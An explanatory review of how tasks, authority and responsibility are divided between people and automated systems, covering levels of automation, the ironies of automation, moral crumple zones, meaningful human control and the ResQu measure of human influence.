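# Allocating control between human and machine: clear responsibility and retained human authority in automated systems

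## How tasks are divided between people and machines

Cruise control holds a car at the speed the driver chose, while the driver steers, watches the road and brakes when something gets in the way. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, use the term function allocation for deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Designers of aircraft, power stations and surgical robots face the same decision, which also raises the questions of who may overrule whom and who answers for the result.

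The division matters because full automation is rarely an option. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a review by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts from whether a whole task must be automated, for instance for safety, and whether it can be. Very few tasks meet both conditions, so most leave something for a person to do.

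### Lists, levels and stages

Research on the subject began with air traffic control. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report for the US National Research Council on how to design a national system for it, and one chapter contained 11 statements comparing people with machines. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint the original, which in shortened form runs:

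| People do better at | Machines do better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
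| Judgement | |

The Fitts list compared people with "present-day machines". Taken literally, it implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the person. But Fitts and his nine co-authors also mentioned cost, training and the upkeep of skills as considerations, and conceded that they could not foresee what engineers would build later. By 1962 Fitts was calling the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

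A two-column list has no room for arrangements in which the machine does part of a function, or does it only with permission. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, met such arrangements in remotely controlled underwater vehicles, and their work gave the field its best-known scale, the levels of automation. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sets out the ten levels in the form now common:

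1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only when its own program calls for it.
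10. It decides and acts alone, and ignores the person.

Cummings points out that the scale is mostly about authority, meaning who may make the final decision, and much less about how people and machines might work together.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, then divided the task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can set a different level of automation for each stage, which a single number for the whole task would not show. A navigation app, for example, collects traffic data and works out travel times without the driver's help, proposes a route that the driver can refuse, and leaves all the driving to the driver. Parasuraman and his colleagues also held that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and much of the later criticism of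 lists and levels builds on this point.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, critics of the Fitts list, reject the question of who does what. In their view, it rests on a myth of substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a human function without changing anything else. Giving a computer the work it is good at creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory of what designers in fact automate. It does well by that standard, since machines mostly do the routine sensing and control, and people mostly keep diagnosis and planning. They also object that the rival theories of human-machine teamwork don't help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function. Both sides seem to have a point. A designer does have to decide who does what, but the Fitts list doesn't help with understanding how that decision changes the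 person's remaining job.

Dickerson and colleagues reviewed what had replaced the Fitts list. They screened 8,729 records of work published after 1983 and kept 123, excluding research on driving because they judged it too different from running a reactor. About 39 per cent of the studies they kept were purely qualitative, allocating tasks by descriptive criteria without measurements. Few cited the Fitts list, but nearly all of those that discussed keeping people involved still assigned decisions to the human and routine work to the machine.

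Their own example shows how crude it can be to divide tasks into two columns, one for people and one for machines. When a tube bursts in a reactor's steam generator, the reactor normally shuts itself down, with the operator as backup. The operator then isolates the damaged generator by following a written procedure, which automation could also do. Natural circulation keeps water moving over the fuel without action by a person or a computer. The work is therefore split among at least the operator, automation and a physical process, and the best split can change from minute to minute.

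For that reason many researchers now prefer dynamic allocation, in which the split shifts during the work. In one scheme the review describes, a robot on an assembly task takes on more steps when its human partner slows down or makes too many errors, and gives them back when the partner recovers. Of the 123 publications, 111 discussed ways to keep people involved, and all of those favoured dynamic over fixed allocation. The review counted recommendations and did not pool measured effects, so it doesn't show how large the advantage is. Jamieson and Skraaning raise a different doubt about the levels. They agree with a fellow researcher that models of this type, built on theories of how people process information, may not describe what operators do in complex systems.

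### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of the work that automation leaves to people is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants whose operators watch an automatic process and take over when it goes wrong. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes an irony, in the sense she made popular, as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

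When a designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible, the operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because they suit a person or fit together. They tend to be the rare and difficult parts of the work, while the machine does the easy parts that used to keep the operator in practice.

Operators who only monitor an automated process gradually lose the skill to control it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After watching for long enough, the expert may handle the plant like a novice. Operators also lose knowledge of the plant, since people recall best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the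 automated plants of the time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

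It is hard for people to keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour; Cummings gives 20 to 30 minutes. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Keeping a log does not ensure that operators pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that if a computer was given the task because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

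Bainbridge's remedies included a short period of manual control in every shift, practice on simulators, and displays that show what the process should be doing. When a failure develops within seconds, people cannot respond in time, so the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant. The last irony is that the automatic systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

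The paper argues from earlier studies and industrial experience and reports no new experiment. The 1951 report had already urged "great caution" about assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over when they broke down, and had warned that pilots who rely on the autopilot may lose some of their manual skill. Direct evidence that automation erodes skill is thin for such a well-known idea. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) found few experiments on the question, since a proper test would have to follow people who use automation and people who agree not to for a long time. Older laboratory work shows a moderate effect of not practising. In one 1958 study, people who had learned to keep a model aircraft level came back one to two years later and did worse for the first 15 minutes than at the end of their training. Other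 studies found that people retain continuous skills of this kind rather well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. If so, emergency procedures may be a bigger worry than a pilot's or driver's feel for the controls.

### Who acts, and when

A person is in the loop when the system cannot proceed until that person acts, and on the loop when the system proceeds by itself but the person can intervene. Level 5 of the scale above, which Dickerson and colleagues call management by consent, puts the person in the loop. Level 6, management by exception, puts the person on the loop. If the person is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the action stops at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. Most of the literature in the 2025 review recommends one of these two levels, so its advice to choose a moderate level does not settle which of these should happen. Many authors use "in the loop" more loosely,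 for anyone who is still following what the system does.

The distinction between shared and traded control comes from Sheridan and Verplank. In shared control, person and machine work on the same task at the same time. In traded control, they take turns, and one of them has full control at any moment. De Winter and colleagues give examples from driving. Control is shared when the steering wheel gently pushes towards the middle of the lane while the driver also steers. Adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to keep a distance from the car in front, is traded control, because the driver hands over speed and later takes it back. One car can have both at once, with shared steering and traded speed. The machine can also start a trade, as when automatic emergency braking takes over by itself. A system that only warns the driver is neither type, because the driver still has to decide and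 act alone.

### Trust and reliance

Whether any of these arrangements works depends partly on how much people rely on the machine, which depends partly on how much they trust it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

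Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who overtrust a machine expect more than it can deliver, and people who distrust it expect less. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* supplied the usual terms for the behaviour that can follow. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to miss failures or make biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and disuse with paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers.

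A person's trust in a machine can be right on average but wrong in a particular case. Lee and See therefore add the concept of resolution, which is how closely a person's trust follows changes in the machine's capability. A driver who trusts automatic steering equally on a freshly painted motorway and on a road with worn lane markings has poor resolution.

### The driving levels

Most engineers and regulators classify car automation using six levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving. At Level 1 the car either steers or controls speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver supervises throughout. In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), Levels 3 to 5 cover systems that perform the complete driving task. At Level 3 the driver must take over on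 request, at Level 4 the car needs no such backup within set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could. Safety systems that step in only for a moment, such as anti-lock brakes, do not count as driving automation because they leave the driver's role unchanged, according to the taxonomy's 2016 edition.

An engineer can tell from the level of automation how the work is divided, but the driver may not know. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Drivers left their lane more often and took longer to regain control when they had been doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift than when they had only been watching the road. Merat and Louw use this result to illustrate the harm done by unclear responsibilities. It is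 weak evidence for that, since the failure came without warning in both drives and the main difference between them was the distracting task.

Two claims recur in this literature, and both can be tested against accidents, legal rules and experiments. The first is that anyone responsible for part of a task needs the time, information, means and permission to control that part. The second is that the division of tasks must be clear to the people doing the work, and that accidents follow when it is not.

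## Why responsibility should not exceed authority or ability

*Towards a dynamic balance between humans and automation* (Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues, 2011), a paper on highly automated cars, states most precisely the claim that a responsible person needs the time, information, means and permission to do the job. It distinguishes four things that people often confuse in ordinary speech.

Control means actually influencing a situation so that it develops, or stays, the way the controller prefers. It normally runs in a loop in which the controller perceives what is happening, chooses an action, acts, and perceives the result. Ability means having what that loop requires, including skill and resources such as time, tools and staff.

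Authority is what a person or machine may do, and designers usually settle it in advance. It consists of control authority, which is permission to carry out a certain share of the control, and control change authority, which is permission to change the shares, for example by switching the automation off. Responsibility covers both the duties assigned beforehand and the judgement others make afterwards. People may also feel responsible for more or less than others hold them responsible for.

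A supervisor in a factory control room might be allowed to stop a robot at any time but be unable to see what it is doing. The stop button gives the supervisor authority, including authority to change who is in control. The supervisor knows how to press the button but cannot tell when to, and so lacks most of the ability. The supervisor also lacks control, since pressing the button would prevent an accident only by luck. Yet the supervisor is still responsible for injuries if the job description includes that responsibility.

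Flemisch and colleagues propose that responsibility should be no greater than authority, and authority no greater than ability. They consider it unfair to give someone responsibility without authority and ability, and unwise to give someone authority without ability. They often draw the shares of control on a scale, with the machine doing 80 per cent and the person 20, but percentages don't show which tasks the person has. The rule is easier to apply to specific tasks. A person should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to do, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to do.

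The rule sets only an upper limit on responsibility. Being able to help someone in danger may make a person responsible for failing to do so. Flemisch and colleagues also want whoever had more control to bear more of the responsibility. A machine cannot be held responsible, so its share falls to the people behind it, such as its developers.

### One job, task by task

Suppose the supervisor answers for everything the robot does while it stacks crates. This duty includes at least five tasks.

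| Task | May the supervisor do it? | Can the supervisor do it? | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start the robot once the floor is clear | Yes | Yes, after walking round it | None |
| Stop it when someone enters its area | Yes | No, the area is out of sight | More information: a camera or an alarm |
| Stop it when the arm swings the wrong way | Yes | No, the swing takes half a second | More time: a slower arm |
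| Take it out of service when the gripper wears out | No, only the production manager may | Yes, the screen shows the wear | More power |
| Keep errors out of the manufacturer's software | No | No | Less responsibility |

The repairs are not interchangeable. A camera would let the supervisor see the arm swing, but half a second would still be too short to react. If a slower arm would make the robot useless, the stop has to be automatic, and whoever builds and maintains it becomes responsible for stopping the arm. Permission to edit the software would give the supervisor authority to match the responsibility, but both would exceed the supervisor's ability. Removing the software from the supervisor's responsibilities helps only if someone else, presumably the manufacturer, takes it on.

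Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues (2019), in *Using Task Descriptions with Explicit Representation of Allocation of Functions*, want designers to routinely record who does the work, who has authority and who is responsible. They did this for each of the ten levels of automation and found that the three do not move steadily from person to computer as the level rises. At level 6, where the computer acts unless the person vetoes in time, they assign responsibility to the person if there was a veto and to the computer (in effect, its designers) if there was none. An employer might well disagree and blame the person for letting the time run out, and the level of automation does not determine which view is right.

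HAVEit, a European research project on automated driving, applied this rule in its design. When the car approached a situation it could not handle, it prompted the driver in advance to take over. It gave up control only when there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. The designers wanted to avoid a control deficit, in which the driver and the car each leave the driving to the other. Flemisch and colleagues, who use this term, consider a deficit worse than a control surplus, in which both steer at once.

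The same project deliberately broke the rule for emergencies too fast for human reactions. The car took over, but the driver could still take control back, despite no longer being able to use it well. The designers accepted this mismatch because the law required that a driver could always override the automation.

### The case for the rule

Flemisch and colleagues mostly state the rule rather than argue for it. A fuller argument has three premises, about fairness, safety and motivation. Each supports the rule independently and faces a different objection.

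The fairness argument assumes that people deserve blame only if they could have acted otherwise. Acting otherwise takes ability and normally permission, so it is unfair to blame people for tasks they are unable or not permitted to do. Captains and managers can still be responsible for what others do, because they have some control over it. People usually hold an airline captain responsible when a less experienced co-pilot causes an accident, even if the captain never touched the controls. The captain could have taken over at any time. Managers can choose, train and instruct their staff, whom Flemisch and colleagues count among a person's resources.

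The power also does not have to exist at the moment of harm. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the familiar example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely by the time of the crash but was responsible for choosing to drink. The premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which requires only that the person could at some point have done something to make the harm less likely. Managers who could not choose their staff, train them or stop the work would not meet even this condition, whatever their job title.

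The principle that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability holds better for ability than for authority. Lacking permission is a weaker excuse than being unable to act, especially when the harm is serious. A supervisor without permission to shut down a dangerous robot can still unplug it, and most people would blame one who stood by while it injured a colleague.

According to the safety premise, assigning a duty doesn't protect people if nobody can perform it. Telling the supervisor to prevent collisions does not stop an arm that swings in half a second. It may even increase the danger if engineers leave out an automatic stop because a person is supposed to be watching. Strict liability seems to count against this premise because it deliberately ignores control, often to make products safer, and makes someone pay for harm whether or not they were at fault. Santoni de Sio and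 van den Hoven note that strict liability requires only a fairly simple causal connection to the harm, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

But a company can fulfill a duty to pay, and a manufacturer that has to pay for every injury has a reason to redesign the robot. If the supervisor had to pay instead, the robot would stay as it was. So strict liability makes people safer when the cost falls on someone who can change the risk, as the rule would recommend. Strict liability also serves to compensate victims, whether or not anyone could have controlled the risk.

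The motivation premise, that people attend to what they can influence, is a psychological claim for which these authors offer little evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite arguments that relying on computers can weaken people's sense of responsibility. Flemisch and colleagues mention a model of work in which high demands with too little autonomy lead to stress, but stress is not inattention. They also say that responsibility motivates people to take control. If so, making people answerable for slightly more than they control might make them more careful, particularly if they accepted the role knowing its limits.

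This objection is partly right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots should check, before taking on the role, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for what follows, even if the system later makes the right action impossible. But that makes the pilot answerable for the check, which was within the pilot's power. It also assumes that the check was possible, so they say that designers must not make it unduly difficult. The pilot must also be free to refuse the role, and someone who needs the wages may not be. And agreeing to watch a display on which little happens does not enable a person to pay effective attention for longer than about half an hour, the limit Bainbridge gave.

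### Double binds and moral crumple zones

Operators can seldom fix a mismatch between their responsibility and their authority or ability, because designers and managers set their duties and powers in advance. One common result is what David Woods and his colleagues call the responsibility-authority double bind, in which people are responsible for an outcome but lack the authority to take the actions they think necessary. Others can then judge whatever they choose to be an error in hindsight.

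After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the managers of one American nuclear plant told staff to follow written procedures exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. When a procedure was bad, workers had to either break the policy or do the job badly. Larry Hirschhorn, who studied the plant, found that workers coped by quietly doing what they thought their managers wanted instead of what the managers had written.

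Software that only gives advice can create the same problem. Woods and his colleagues studied expert systems that diagnosed faults by asking the operator questions. The operator's main job was to supply data, but the operator was still responsible for the diagnosis and could fail in three ways: rejecting good advice, following bad advice, or rightly distrusting bad advice and then failing to solve the problem alone. The operator formally had the final say, but the program controlled the problem-solving process.

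*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system, who is blamed after an accident, to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by placing the blame on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control.

Elish's first case is Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much was left. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but objects that the coverage paid too little attention to the designers of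 the control room, the regulators, and the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. In terms of the rule, the operators' authority exceeded their ability, because they controlled the pumps but lacked the information to use them well.

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board, is less clear-cut. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and they stalled the aircraft. Elish writes that they should have had the knowledge and time to recover. But the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. She also writes that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the handover itself leads to an accident,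 the pilot is therefore the only part of the system that can officially have failed. She thinks a moral crumple zone is more than a scapegoat because the operator can be blamed without anyone intending it.

Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses. The technician could not have known anything was wrong, and by the time the press blamed the computer, investigators had spent months on the case and found the manufacturer at fault. The contrast suggests that people with partial control are more exposed to blame than people with none, perhaps because they visibly did something. But Elish chose these accidents to illustrate a concept, so they cannot show how often operators are blamed.

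A double bind exists while people are working, even if nothing goes wrong, whereas a moral crumple zone appears only when others look for someone to blame. People who were never in a double bind can also be blamed in this way. Other drivers often ran into the back of Google's self-driving test cars, and Google's reports attributed nearly all its cars' accidents to human drivers. Elish suggests that the cars may have helped to cause some of these collisions by driving more cautiously than people expected. The drivers behind had no duty to supervise the test cars. Managers can end a double bind by changing someone's duties or powers, but that would not have helped these drivers, who needed investigators to look for causes beyond the nearest person.

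### Tracking and tracing

The opposite danger is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Campaigners and governments raised it in debates about autonomous weapons, and many demanded "meaningful human control" without explaining in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for such control. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. They add that a person whose actions affect the outcome still lacks meaningful control if they do not understand what the system can do.

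Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would have behaved differently if those facts or reasons had been different. They illustrate this with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A weapon that picked out enemies by a similar shortcut would fail the tracking condition even if it happened to hit only legitimate targets.

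The reasons don't have to be the operator's own. For example, a self-driving car should follow the traffic rules, not one driver's unusual interpretation of them. Designers can also meet the condition by changing the system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful control on a road closed to cyclists.

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects. A single person must meet both requirements. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

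Tracing requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain, while the rule about authority and ability applies to everyone with a duty. A well-informed chief engineer could satisfy the tracing condition for the factory robot, and the supervisor who cannot see it might still have to answer for injuries. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, bring the two ideas together in four properties that engineers can design for:

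- The designers state explicitly where the system ought to operate, as well as where it technically can, and keep it within those limits.
- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in control.
- The people involved have enough ability and authority for the responsibility they carry, as in the rule above.
- People who make morally important decisions about the system know that they are responsible for them, and anyone examining an outcome can find the decisions behind it.

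One example is software that scores job applicants' video interviews. The hiring manager has final authority over who gets the job, but that is not enough without the ability to exercise it. A manager who merely signs off on the software's recommendations is not really using that authority, and one who receives the assessments only after the selection is over has no control.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues arrived at the four properties by structured brainstorming and illustrated them with two scenarios, but did not test whether systems with these properties work better. The third property looks the easiest to check, because a designer can go through the tasks one by one. Moral limits are harder to check, and the group concedes that they will stay blurred because people disagree about morality and much of what matters morally cannot be measured. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had a narrower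 aim in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*. They worked towards design requirements from the tracking condition alone, for cars that either the driver or the automation can drive.

Researchers also disagree about what "meaningful" adds to "control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an autonomous weapon for an unlawful attack does have meaningful control of it, and is guilty for that reason. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, also use "meaningful" to refer to social and ethical qualities. For them, a drug dealer with a well-trained attack dog has effective control but not meaningful control, while a police officer with a well-trained dog can have both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's narrower usage seems more helpful for deciding who should answer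 for a machine, because it leaves the commander and the drug dealer fully responsible.

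## Measuring whether the human has any real influence

A job description can give someone the final say over a machine, but it doesn't show whether that person ever changes the result. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure the person's influence. It separates role responsibility, the duties that come with a job, from causal responsibility, how much a person's actions shape the outcome.

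A person can be responsible for a system's decisions without having real influence over them if they lack authority, as in the double bind, or ability. But even a person with both authority and ability may seldom do anything the machine would not have done anyway. People tend to overlook this possibility because such a person is fully in charge on paper.

### How the score works

The ResQu model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Tossing a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and tossing a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0 because the result is certain.

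Let Y be the machine's output and Z the action finally taken. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone looks at the machine's output, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Douer and Meyer's score for human influence is the share of the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's output is known. They credit this share to the person because nothing else in their model affects the action. A score of 0 means that the machine's output completely determines the action, and a score of 1 means that the output doesn't help predict it. This version applies to a machine that gives a single verdict. The general formula also accounts for everything the machine measured and computed in reaching its output.

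Suppose an alarm on a factory pump reads "fault" in half of all checks. An operator decides each time whether to stop the pump, and goes against the alarm as often when it reads "fault" as when it doesn't. The pump stops in half of all checks, so H(Z) is 1 bit and the score is H(Z|Y). If the operator goes against the alarm in a proportion p of checks, the score equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For p = 0.2, that is 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72.

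| Cases in which the operator departs from the alarm | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| None | 0 |

The operator formally decides every case in every row of the table, yet the score ranges from 0 to 1. At a departure rate of 1%, a colleague who could see only the alarm would predict the operator's decision correctly 99 times out of 100.

The score is easy to misread as a more familiar percentage. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a paper on how researchers should disclose AI use in mathematical work, warns that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless someone specifies the quantity. Douer and Meyer do specify one, but a score of 0.72 still doesn't mean that the operator did 72 per cent of the work, changed 72 per cent of the decisions or deserves 72 per cent of the blame.

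### What the model predicts

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides whether to attack. The operator has some independent information, such as a camera image when the machine uses radar. They assumed an ideal operator who knows how accurate the machine is, agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of error would be, and combines the two sources of information perfectly.

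The operator's score depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from other objects. This ability is usually measured by d′, the distance between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a non-target, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the observer is guessing. When the machine's d′ is more than twice the operator's, the operator's score falls below 0.2, and beyond three times it is close to zero. When the machine's d′ is less than a third of the operator's, the score is close to 1. If the two are equally good, the operator scores 0.4 to 0.6, and if they are equally poor, 0.6 to 0.8, because a poor machine gives the operator little reason to change a decision.

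Someone working with a much better machine should agree with it nearly all the time, so a low score is not a sign that the operator is lazy or badly trained. Douer and Meyer conclude that a rule requiring a human in the loop can fail to secure meaningful human control, since the person may satisfy the rule and still have almost no effect.

An exception occurs when the operator and the designers have very different priorities. The machine classifies an object as a target only when the evidence passes a threshold. If that threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the operator's, the operator's score is between 0.4 and 0.5, even when the machine is three times better at telling targets from other objects. The score would be below 0.1 if the thresholds were similar. It rises because the operator has good reason to discount even an accurate machine if it is set to avoid the wrong kind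 of mistake.

Douer and Meyer's model can give the same score to a weapon that fires only if the operator approves and to one that fires unless the operator objects, because the operator has the same information and makes the same choice in both. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) treats the two arrangements as causally different, because only the first needs a person's contribution to produce a decision. This disagreement matters only when the operator might not decide in time, for example because of distraction or overload. Douer and Meyer say that their model ignores time, so their result is a poor reason for treating the two designs as equally safe.

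### How real people compare

An ideal operator is only a benchmark, so in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played quality inspectors judging items shown as rectangles. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed the machine's classification before the student accepted or rejected each item. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a sound item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

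Half of the students saw rectangles that were easy to tell apart (a d′ of 2.3) and half saw difficult ones (a d′ of 1). Every student worked with both a good machine (a d′ of 2.3) and a poor one (a d′ of 1), for 100 items each. The first 50 items were for learning. The experimenters compared the ideal operator's score with the score calculated from the students' choices, and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

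| Student | Machine | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt contribution (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Poor | 0.87 | 0.85 | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 0.47 | 0.60 | 3.9 |
| Poor | Poor | 0.69 | 0.77 | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 0.12 | 0.46 | 2.5 |

A second experiment, with 30 students, tested the exception about priorities. Each student worked with difficult rectangles and two good machines. The first machine shared the students' priorities, and the second caught almost every defect but also flagged 65 per cent of the sound items. The model predicted scores of 0.12 with the first machine and 0.73 with the second, and the students' choices gave 0.43 and 0.85. As predicted, the students relied much less on the machine with different priorities.

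Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the predicted and measured averages had a correlation of 0.98. The model ordered the conditions very well, but a correlation can be high even when the predicted values are wrong. In both experiments, poor inspectors with a good machine had far more influence than the model predicted for an ideal inspector. In the first, this extra influence made their work worse. Their decisions had a combined d′ of about 2.0, below the machine's own 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light.

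The students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed the measured scores. However, a statistical analysis found that the ratings depended more on their opinion of the machine than on their actual contribution. The students also learned after every item whether they had been right, and operators who rarely get such feedback may judge their contribution less accurately.

### A zero in the dairy

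*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor on each of 30 milk tanks alerts the control room when the tank is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor fails and reports a full tank as empty. If the operator trusts the alert and flushes the tank, the detergent ruins the milk.

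Only about one alert in 4,000 is false. The operators thought they could tell from memory whether a tank was empty about nine times in ten, which is far less reliable than the sensor. Even if an operator believes the tank still holds milk after an alert, the chance that it is empty is 99.8 per cent. A mistaken flush costs about 5,040 shekels, and an unnecessary walk to the tank costs about 750 in lost production. Obeying every alert is cheapest, so the ideal operator's score is 0.

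The researchers then described to five people at the factory an accident in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker all held the operator in the story fully responsible. In another story, the operator doubted an alert, went to look, and found it was correct. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay.

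The supervisor could argue that a call would probably have exposed the false alert in the first story. The absent supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. The model did not include the option of calling. As a policy, though, it would mean calling about some of the 144 alerts that arrive each day to catch one false alert a month. By the factory's figures, a call about a typical alert would save little more than one shekel on average. A display of when each tank was last filled would have given the operator the same information without a call, and might have raised the score above zero.

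Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and five people are too few to show how managers in general assign blame. They also interpret the answers as showing a tendency to hold others more responsible than oneself, and write that the laboratory study found it too. But in the published account of those experiments, students judged another person's responsibility much as they judged their own once the rating scales were aligned. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) better supports the idea that blame doesn't follow contribution. In one of its experiments, people read about a human and an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts, and the researchers varied which one gave the instructions and which carried them out. Participants judged the human to be more of a cause, and more to blame, than an AI in the equivalent role.

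### Where the score goes wrong

An operator who ignores the pump alarm and tosses a coin scores 1, the highest possible score. The alarm doesn't help predict the decision, and the formula attributes all the remaining uncertainty to the operator, whether it comes from expertise or chance. An operator who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates scores 0, because the alarm then predicts the decision perfectly. An operator who never stops the pump has no score, because H(Z) is zero and the formula divides by it. The score measures how poorly the machine's output predicts the action, which matches the person's influence only when they use real information sensibly.

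The formula also does not account for the stakes of each decision. An operator who departs from the alarm once in 10,000 cases scores about 0.0015, even if that one decision prevents an explosion. Averages work well for comparing designs over thousands of routine decisions, but many operators are there to handle the rare exceptions.

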